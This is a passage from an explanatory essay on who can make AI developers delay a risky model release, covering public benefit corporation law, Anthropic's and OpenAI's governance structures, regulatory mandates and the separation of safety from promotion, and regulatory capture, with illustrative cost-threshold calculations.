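Case law on how this works in practice is scarce, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, which counts nearly two dozen of these companies on public markets or about to join them. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery gave its first written decision on their directors' duties in a sale of control, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The court held that the directors need not seek the best price for shareholders, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). It mentioned that a stricter review might be possible but relied on the statutory protection, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of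 Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). A public benefit corporation can therefore turn down a high bid from a buyer it considers dangerous, an option that Twitter's directors lacked, on Gadinis's account.

The public cannot enforce any of this. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Section 367 lets only shareholders sue over the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. These shareholders are mostly people who would lose money if the company were too cautious. Someone injured in an AI disaster might sue the company for the damage, but couldn't sue its directors for balancing badly.

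A stock market listing makes this a little more accessible. Two per cent of Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion, but $2 million buys about 21,000 shares at their first-day closing price. A foundation or a group of worried investors could afford that. They would still have to overcome the legal protection for directors, using whatever evidence they could get from outside the company.

The law's reporting rule is a weak check. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the measures and outside certification is optional, so the company can largely assess itself. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside Silicon Valley may not even ask the right questions about what counts as public benefit.

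### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has added two further layers of control. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, said the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of directors over time. The other layer is newer. Before the company sold shares to the public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

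Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, divides these powers among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders themselves | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
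| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders keep their 50.1% of the vote no matter how many new shares the company issues or how many of their own they give away. Figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. If a majority of them can't agree how to vote, the votes of their special share split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

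Public investors have almost no say. The prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even if the founders leave, shareholders will find the board hard to replace. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. An activist fund that wanted faster releases would have little hope of forcing them by a vote.

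It is less clear whether the trust could force a slower release. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, though news reports commonly say it appoints four. Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on this one.

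The trust can therefore count on replacing only three directors in a dispute with the founders. The board might split three to three, and someone the founders had accepted would hold the deciding vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing.

Replacing directors is also a clumsy way to stop one model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust also normally learns of a release decision only after it is made. By the time trustees had read the risk report, found replacements for three directors and waited for the new board to act, customers might have been using the model for months. Trustees may have more influence before a dispute gets that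 far, because directors know that trustees can remove them.

The choice of trustees matters too. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and points out that the founders helped select the first ones. In October, the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are independent-minded and have a lot to lose from a scandal, but none made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body.

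The founders could also get rid of the trust, though NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would take the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. The need for all seven founders to agree is a real obstacle, since any one of them could save the trust. But the trust agreement isn't public, according to loops, so outsiders can't check exactly how the trust could end.

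### The share price still matters

The share offering closed on 20 November, after the company and existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price rose to just over $97 on the first day of trading. Buyers knew they were getting hardly any control.

Investors without control can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt the people who have it. Each co-founder holds more than $20 billion in shares, by NPR's figures, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion. If investors reacted to a delayed model by marking the shares down 10%, each founder would lose over $2 billion on paper and employees would lose about $23 billion. The founders' pledges to give money away reduce the effect on them, but the causes they plan to support would lose money instead.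 No such pledge has been reported for most employees, and their votes might help to dissolve the trust.

Anthropic also has very large bills to pay. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand before the offering. Customers or investors will have to cover most of the difference. Special voting shares can stop investors from dismissing the founders, but investors can still refuse to buy new shares.

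When trading opened, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and would not bend to business pressure. He added that the money raised made this easier, which is reasonable, since a company with plenty of cash can afford to wait. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as less bold, because it describes slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

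Being listed on a stock exchange may help safety by making a company more open. Gadinis expects investors to ask public companies many more questions, and thinks the resulting openness could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's charter. Investors can also sue over misleading answers, and they have better lawyers than the general public. But investors mostly ask about risks to their investment, and may not be very interested in a danger that falls mainly on other people.

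### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. On paper, this gives the foundation more control over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, because founders and shareholders elect none of OpenAI's directors.

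Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. Campaigners dispute how much power the committee has in practice, but its written authority is fairly clear.

If the committee does nothing, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The committee therefore has to step in against a decision that management has made or is about to make, probably with customers waiting. Saying no would be easier if every release needed the committee's approval, because asking for another month of tests would then be a normal part of the process.

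Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly making grants. She still worries about the overlap because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote there.

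The attorney general's involvement gives OpenAI's structure a public overseer with no shares in the company, which the law on public benefit corporations does not provide. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they have a reason to ask whether OpenAI's foundation is keeping its promises. But an attorney general does not carry out safety inspections and would have to find out that something had gone wrong before acting.

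OpenAI has not yet had to manage these pressures as a listed company. It filed preliminary papers for a share offering in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR.

### Founder control without a safety mission

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are insulated from outside shareholders but have no public benefit purpose. Their founders hold most of the votes through special shares, so outside investors can't outvote them on safety or anything else. Mark Zuckerberg could delay a Meta model for a year, and the business judgment rule would very likely protect the decision. He could also release it tomorrow, since Meta's structure doesn't require him to consider people outside the company and gives no trust or foundation the power to object.

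Investors there have influence through the share price. Both companies pay many employees partly in shares, and a long fall in the price makes those employees harder to keep. Even very profitable companies may also need outside money. In October 2026, KSL reported that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. A founder with a majority of the votes still has to persuade investors to buy that many shares.

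This may help explain why the profitable parent companies scored so poorly on governance in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. Founders who can disregard shareholders' votes are free to be careful if they want to be, but shareholders then can't make them set up a risk committee, and few other groups could. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was never legally binding.

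### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board has used its most drastic power once, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. At the time, the non-profit's directors controlled the company outright and owed their first duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors, so their legal right to dismiss him was hardly in doubt.

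Altman was back within five days. Nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and investors had pressed for his return. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that reportedly valued the company at about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

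An outside review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, though people sometimes describe the episode as a safety board losing to commercial interests. It therefore can't show how staff would respond if a board blocked a model after a bad test result. Many might have supported that decision, particularly if the board had published its reasons, whereas in 2023 it gave staff very little explanation.

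A board can have full legal control and still be unable to enforce a decision. An AI company's value lies largely in its researchers and its access to computing power, and both can go elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would have the same problem if they removed three directors and the founders and most of the staff opposed the decision. Even shareholders with no votes could add to the pressure by offering to fund whatever the staff do next.

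### Do mission guardians do more harm than good?

Critics can argue that trustees and non-profit directors who are meant to guard a company's mission harm both investors and the mission. These guardians lose no money when they are wrong, usually have other jobs, and get most of their information about the company from the managers they oversee. Investors bear the risk that they will wreck a healthy business, as OpenAI's board nearly did. If the guardians challenge executives and fail, the mission suffers too, because the directors who cared most about it leave and the executives become more secure. A founder's simple promise to be careful might do less damage than this kind of oversight.

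Defenders reply that the trustees are meant to have no money at stake. Anthropic's prospectus, as Ortutay quotes it, says the arrangements aim to minimise trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance so that they can judge whether it is striking the right balance. A director with $20 billion in shares knows far more about the company than a trustee does, but also has a much stronger reason to believe good news about a model. On this view, badly informed trustees need staff, documents and access to outside testers.

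The claim that investors suffer is hard to test. Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock after reading about the trust, so they were evidently willing to accept it, although they might have paid more without it. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares. Since 1980, these companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That is mildly reassuring about founder control. But founders of very promising companies can demand special shares more easily than other founders, which might explain the whole difference. Few of these companies also had anything like an independent trust.

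Harm to the mission is the more serious charge, and it depends a good deal on the guardians' powers. OpenAI's old board could dismiss the chief executive, and when it did, everyone's job and savings were in question over a weekend. The company's current safety committee can hold back a single model without dismissing anyone. Staff would probably find that much easier to accept, and investors would lose a few months of sales rather than their company. But the committee would still base its decision largely on tests that management had designed and run.

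## What does a regulator weigh instead of profit?

A regulator has a mandate, the law that sets out what it must protect and what powers it has. It has no share in a developer's profit and owes no duty to the developer's shareholders, so an official who orders the company to hold back a model doesn't lose a bonus or see their own shares fall in value. Many mandates still require officials to count what a rule costs the industry, on the reasonable ground that its customers, workers and shareholders are members of the public too.

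A regulator that counts these costs will still get a different total than the company does. If $1.5 billion of the developer's $2 billion loss in the delay example went to a rival with a similar model, the regulator would count only the other $0.5 billion. The delay would then be worth ordering if it cut the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, leaving aside what users lose while they wait.

### Laws that forbid counting costs and laws that require it

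The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to ignore costs in one part of its work and consider them in another. The agency must set national limits on common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". After it revised its limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997, a trucking association, other companies and three states sued, arguing among other things that it should have considered what the limits would cost.

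In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets national air quality limits under the Clean Air Act. The agency must find the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, reduce it to leave a margin of safety, and set the limit at that level. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that Congress had told the agency to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, so the court shouldn't read the same permission into a part that didn't mention it.

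The challengers replied that an expensive limit can harm people's health, for instance by closing factories and impoverishing their workers. Scalia accepted this but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere, by letting the agency waive deadlines for plants essential to public health or welfare. Officials also consider cost when they write emission rules for new factories and cars. Cost therefore affects how quickly and by what means industry must clean the air, but not how clean the air must eventually be.

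Soon after the ruling, Resources' *Clean Air* objected by asking how disproportionate a burden society is willing to bear for clean air. Scientists also haven't found a level of fine particles that is completely harmless, so officials who cared only about health would have no obvious place to stop tightening the limit. They do stop somewhere, so they must be judging how much risk is tolerable, even if they can't defend that judgment by pointing to cost.

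A different part of the Act requires the agency to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The agency considered cost irrelevant to that finding. It estimated that regulation would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, and that the benefits of lower toxic emissions, as far as it could quantify them, were worth $4 million to $6 million. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agency had acted unreasonably. Scalia, again writing for the majority, argued that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good. The agency had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, though the court let it choose how.

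The agency's analysis also estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year, roughly four to nine times the cost. This total included the side benefits of removing fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which the equipment for toxic emissions also captures. Whether the rule appeared worth its cost therefore depended on which benefits officials counted.

This problem would be worse for a regulator that had to weigh costs before delaying an AI model. The developer could estimate a month of lost sales fairly reliably, but nobody has good data on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A duty to consider cost still lets officials take into account harms they can't quantify, but the side with firm numbers would probably have an advantage in court.

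### Britain's duty to consider growth

British law gives many regulators a milder instruction. The UK Parliament's *Deregulation Act 2015* (2015) requires them to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" and to consider the importance of acting only when needed and in proportion. The duty, which took effect in 2017, doesn't dictate what they decide. The UK government's official guidance, *Growth Duty* (2024), says the aim isn't growth at the expense of necessary protections and that other duties may take precedence. According to a UK government impact assessment, one reason for the duty was that some regulators considered their protective work incompatible with economic concerns.

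It is unclear how much difference the duty makes. *Regulating for growth* (2026), by the public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, surveyed 56 regulators, and 71% reported taking specific steps to carry out the duty. The energy regulator, for example, said it had contributed to the decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. But the government had no data to show whether any of this had affected growth, and the responsible department didn't have a definitive list of the regulators the duty covers.

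The National Audit Office also found that ministers want regulators to be less averse to risk but haven't asked departments to say how much more risk they would accept. In its mortgage example, a regulator that relaxes the test of whether borrowers can afford a loan lets more people buy homes, but more of them will be repossessed. An official who has to be bolder without a stated limit can only guess how many extra repossessions are acceptable.

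The government has since planned to strengthen the duty through a Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) say the bill would cover leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees safety at work, and that ministers could issue "strategic steers" on what growth means in each field. The bill would also let companies test products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules. The government says regulators would still put their core duties first. In July, its *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026) promised that the steers would replace one-size-fits-all guidance. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) described the testing powers as still to come.

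### Taking promotion away from safety officials

A duty to consider growth is weaker than a duty to promote an industry. Several governments have given one agency the job of both promoting an industry and keeping it safe, and then changed their minds.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the best-known case. A 1954 law made it responsible for nuclear weapons and for both developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Governing Legislation*. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and where plants could be built were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle development and regulation. Congress gave safety regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. The AEC's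 other work went to a research and development agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

Supporters of nuclear power had a good reason to want safety regulation separated from promotion. An agency that does both can't reassure anyone who distrusts reactors, even when its engineers are right. The NRC (2014) credits the split with ensuring "credible oversight", though it is describing its own origins.

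The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar dual mandate from 1958 until Congress removed it in 1996 to make safety paramount. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* connects the change to criticism of the agency after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May of that year. In the congressional debate that followed, one senator complained that the law had directed the FAA to promote air commerce and "keep an eye on safety as well". But the FAA remained a single agency in the same department, so its safety staff mostly got a clearer instruction rather than the new bosses and separate organisation that the nuclear split had created.

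A public agency can have revenue to protect even though it makes no profit. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them for the government, and inspected their rigs. More drilling meant more public revenue. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the Department of the Interior divided leasing, revenue collection and safety among three offices. All three still reported to the same cabinet secretary, who therefore faced the same conflict between revenue and safety.

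Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The new law also restricted transfers of staff back to the parts of government that promote nuclear energy. Without such limits, an inspector who expects to return to the economy ministry in two years has a reason to avoid annoying its officials, even if the regulator is formally separate from the ministry.

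It's hard to tell how much any of these separations improved safety, because each followed a disaster or a long controversy, and governments usually introduced new rules and paid closer attention at the same time. The argument for separation is more convincing than the evidence. When one agency has both jobs, its head can settle a conflict between them in private. Two agencies have to argue it before ministers or legislators, so outsiders are more likely to hear about it.

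Separating regulation from promotion also has a drawback. An agency that answers only for nuclear safety has little reason to consider people who die from coal smoke because nobody built a reactor. Such worries motivated the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to call for efficient licensing that doesn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. The mission statement the commission adopted in early 2025 includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. This only partly restores the old model, since the Department of Energy still promotes nuclear energy and the NRC doesn't develop reactors. But NRC staff now have an official reason to regard an unnecessary delay as a failure.

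### Where governments have put their AI offices

In 1974, Congress separated the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. Neither the European nor the American government office for advanced AI has that kind of separation. The European AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, but its tasks also include supporting innovation. It is part of the European Commission's technology department, which also funds AI research and encourages European businesses to use AI.

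The conflict could make the office either stricter or more lenient. Most frontier developers are American, so officials who want European AI companies to succeed may not mind being strict with their foreign competitors. They might be more lenient with a European developer such as Mistral, or with any company whose models European businesses depend on.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says the centre will evaluate commercial AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but will also help to "enhance U.S. innovation". It is the industry's main point of contact in government and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. The centre is part of the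 Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* presents its work as helping to deliver America's AI Action Plan.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it is an evaluator, not a regulator. Because it cannot halt a release, it faces no temptation to hold back from doing so. Its dual role could still affect which tests it runs and how it describes the results, particularly when it compares American models with Chinese ones. This concern about its position isn't evidence that anyone has softened a finding.

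One practical argument for keeping AI promotion and safety oversight together is that few people understand frontier models well. A small safety office cut off from the rest of a technology department might struggle to recruit them or to learn what developers are planning. The nuclear agencies had a similar problem in 1975 because both needed nuclear engineers, but Congress separated them anyway. A government could also keep its experts in one building but give safety staff their own budget, their own right to publish and a head whom the promoting ministry can't dismiss.

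### How strict would a regulator be?

The delay example can show how much a regulator's mandate and habits matter. If the delay costs $2 billion and the disaster would cause $500 billion in harm, a neutral regulator, which weighs every dollar of cost and harm equally, uses society's threshold of 0.4 percentage points.

Officials may not be neutral. Some might count the benefits lost through delay at a tenth of their real value, because nobody blames them for those losses. They would treat the delay as costing $0.2 billion and order it if it cut the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points. Others might count public harm at a fifth of its real value, either because they have grown too close to the industry or because they count only harm within their own country when four fifths of it would fall abroad. They would treat the disaster as a $100 billion loss and order the delay only if it cut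 the risk by more than 2 percentage points.

| Who decides | Delays the model if risk falls by more than | Most that one mistake costs society, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator that may not consider cost | 0 points | $2 billion |
| Regulator that counts lost benefits at a tenth | 0.04 points | $1.8 billion |
| Neutral regulator | 0.4 points | None |
| Regulator that counts public harm at a fifth | 2 points | $8 billion |
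| Company that could pay $50 billion at most | 4 points | $18 billion |

The last column gives the worst case just on the wrong side of each threshold. If a delay would cut the risk by almost 2 percentage points, it would save society nearly $10 billion on average and cost $2 billion, so a regulator that approves the release without the delay forgoes an average net benefit to society of about $8 billion.

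Even the regulator that undercounts harm is stricter here than the company. It would be as lax only if it counted harm at a tenth of its full value. But the comparison depends on how much the company has to lose. With another $150 billion of future profits at stake, the company's own threshold falls to 1 point. A regulator that acts only above 2 points would then add nothing, since the company would already be waiting in every case where the regulator would order it to.

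Excessive caution can cost more than the table suggests. One needless delay wastes at most the $2 billion it costs, but a regulator can order many. Ten delays that each cut the risk by 0.05 points would cost society $20 billion and save it $2.5 billion. The net loss of $17.5 billion is almost as large as the loss from the company's worst single mistake.

Officials couldn't apply these thresholds precisely. Nobody can tell whether a month of testing cuts the chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points or by 0.4, and OpenAI treats its own tests only as proxies for the danger. Much therefore depends on who has to prove the case. Uncertainty keeps a model off the market if the developer must show that it is safe enough, but allows its release if the regulator must show that a delay would do more good than harm. Two equally neutral regulators could make opposite decisions about the same model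 because legislators had given them different burdens of proof.

### Blame in drug approval

Drug regulation shows why officials might undercount the benefits of a product they hold back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. If officials approve a dangerous drug, doctors can often identify the patients it injured, and reporters can interview their families. Some patients die because officials delay a drug that would have saved them, but usually nobody can say which ones.

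Suppose a drug would save 400 patients and kill 50 through a side effect. An official who weighs all these lives equally would approve it, but one who gives each life saved a tenth of the weight of each death would reject it, because the 400 lives saved would count as only 40 against the 50 deaths.

The FDA's staff learned to be careful from the agency's most famous success. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it without better evidence. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress tightened the law in 1962. Kelsey was right, but a president is unlikely to give anyone a medal for approving a good drug six months early. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he couldn't find any congressional investigation into a failure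 to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too numerous to count.

In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) make a related argument about British government as a whole. Ministers face constant pressure to regulate after something goes wrong, while the costs of a new rule fall on businesses, consumers and public services and don't appear in the department's own budget. This is close to the externality that leads companies to take too little care, except that here the government is leaving out costs that fall on others. Kingman and Vadera point out that the number of British regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, but this doesn't show that there are too many, since some of the new bodies may be worth more than they cost.

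Blame can also push officials to act faster. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters because they were dying while promising drugs went through trials. They made the victims of delay visible, and the agency began to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases faster. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual standard of statistical proof was far too strict for drugs against pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but slightly too lax for drugs against some less deadly diseases. This suggests that officials aren't always too cautious.

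The idea that fear of blame makes regulators overcautious may fit AI poorly. A drug stays off the market until officials approve it, so officials who do nothing avoid blame for side effects. But if a regulator has to step in to stop an AI release, the model comes out when officials do nothing. An order to delay it would be visible, and nobody would know if it had prevented a disaster. The company would be angry and well funded, and it could explain the delay to millions of waiting users.

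Fear of blame could easily make officials too lenient before a major AI disaster. After one, the victims would be visible, and the same officials would have a strong incentive to overreact. A regulator's threshold for acting might fall from 2 points to 0.04 within a few weeks, even if the regulator had learned very little from the disaster about the next model.

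## What can turn a regulator away from safety?

Officials who fear blame are responding to the public, or to politicians who claim to speak for it. Companies also pressure them, and more steadily, because a company deals with its regulator every week while most voters pay attention only after a disaster. When this pressure steers regulation toward the industry's interests and away from the public's, economists call it regulatory capture. Politicians can also push a regulator away from safety for their own reasons, and much of what happened to AI oversight in the United States in 2026 looks more like that than like capture.

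### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. Before him, economists had mostly explained it as a government's attempt to correct a market failure. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* quotes his view that an industry's regulation is normally "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now associate his article with the phrase "regulatory capture", though he never used it.

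Suppose a weaker testing rule would save three developers $500 million each but expose 300 million people to extra risk, at a cost of $10 per person. The public would lose $3 billion, twice what the companies would gain. But hardly anyone would spend an afternoon reading about AI rules to avoid a $10 loss. Each company could spend tens of millions on lobbyists and campaign donations and still gain far more than it spent, and three companies can easily agree on who pays for what. Politicians need money and votes, and they hear mostly from the companies on this question.

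Stigler tested his theory against the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight mainly over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Road safety alone would not explain that pattern.

Stigler's theory fits AI disasters uncomfortably well, since the future victims don't know who they are and can't organise. That doesn't mean an AI regulator would be useless. An essay in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats. His theory also can't easily explain laws like the Clean Air Act, which imposed heavy costs on organised industries to benefit a scattered public.

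Organised groups other than developers also have a stake in AI regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who could all pressure a central AI regulator. They might push for stricter rules to protect their jobs from competition, rather than to reduce risks such as dangerous pathogens or threats to power grids.

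### Paying for silence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) showed how an industry can gain power over a regulator by knowing more than the government does. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a company. Only the company knows whether its costs are high or low. If the legislature can't tell, it has to let the company earn enough to cover high costs, and a low-cost company keeps the difference. So the legislature sends the agency to investigate. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof and report that it found nothing.

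If a regulator has proof that would cost a company money, the company will reward the regulator for staying silent, up to the amount it would otherwise lose. The reward could be a bribe, but it could also be a future job or simply an easy working relationship.

For an AI developer, the damaging secret would be a bad test result. In the delay example, proof that a model needs more testing costs the company $2 billion. Over four years, a job that pays $500,000 a year more than the civil service would give an official an extra $2 million, and would cost the company a thousandth as much as the delay.

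In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature has two defences. It can reward the agency for reporting proof by at least as much as the company could offer for hiding it, but a government is unlikely to pay an official $2 million for an unwelcome test result. Or it can reduce what the company gains from the agency's silence by using cruder contracts that leave less to hide. Laffont and David Martimort later studied another defence, splitting the investigation between two agencies. Silencing one agency is then worth much less to the company, because the other might find the same evidence.

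The model also predicts that an interest group is most powerful when it wants the legislature to stay ignorant. AI developers are well placed to keep it ignorant because they hold most of the evidence about their own models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that fast technical change and concentrated resources make an industry more prone to capture, and that officials who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it.

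Companies have little to gain from capturing a regulator that sees almost nothing. Giving officials access to training records and the power to halt a release makes them more useful to the public, but also gives companies a much stronger reason to try to influence them.

### When is it really capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people allege capture far more often than they show it. A lenient decision may instead be a mistake, or it may be correct. They say that to prove capture, someone has to set out a defensible idea of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

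They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different agency, from weak capture, where industry influence makes the regulation worse but the regulation still does more good than harm. Most people who call for abolishing a captured regulator assume strong capture. Evidence of influence usually supports only weak capture, and the obvious remedy for that is to repair the agency.

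In the same book, the law scholar James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials may adopt an industry's outlook, without any bargain, because they admire its people, went to the same universities or see them socially. This is hard to prove, since the officials sincerely believe what they say. It's a serious possibility in AI, where government testers and company researchers often come from the same small field.

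### Drug deadlines and departing officials

There is direct evidence from other fields that companies sway officials. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared about 30 US federal rules with the nearly 1,700 public comments that agencies received on the drafts. The final rules moved toward what business commenters had asked for but not toward what others wanted, and they moved further when a larger share of the comments came from business. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but it doesn't show that the changes were bad, because businesses may have pointed out real errors.

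A regulator's funding can also affect its decisions. Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these fees now cover roughly two thirds of its spending on drug review. In return, the agency aims to decide on most applications by a fixed deadline. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that approvals began to cluster just before these deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the agency's most serious warning.

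Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern. FDA staff disputed the data at the time, but in a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines.

If the effect is real, the deadline probably caused it, not the fees. Reviewers who ran out of time had to choose between missing a target and approving a drug they still had questions about. The fee law also expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry that pays the fees. An AI regulator could charge fees without promising fast reviews in exchange. Tying fees to a 30-day review would recreate the problem for models that may need longer.

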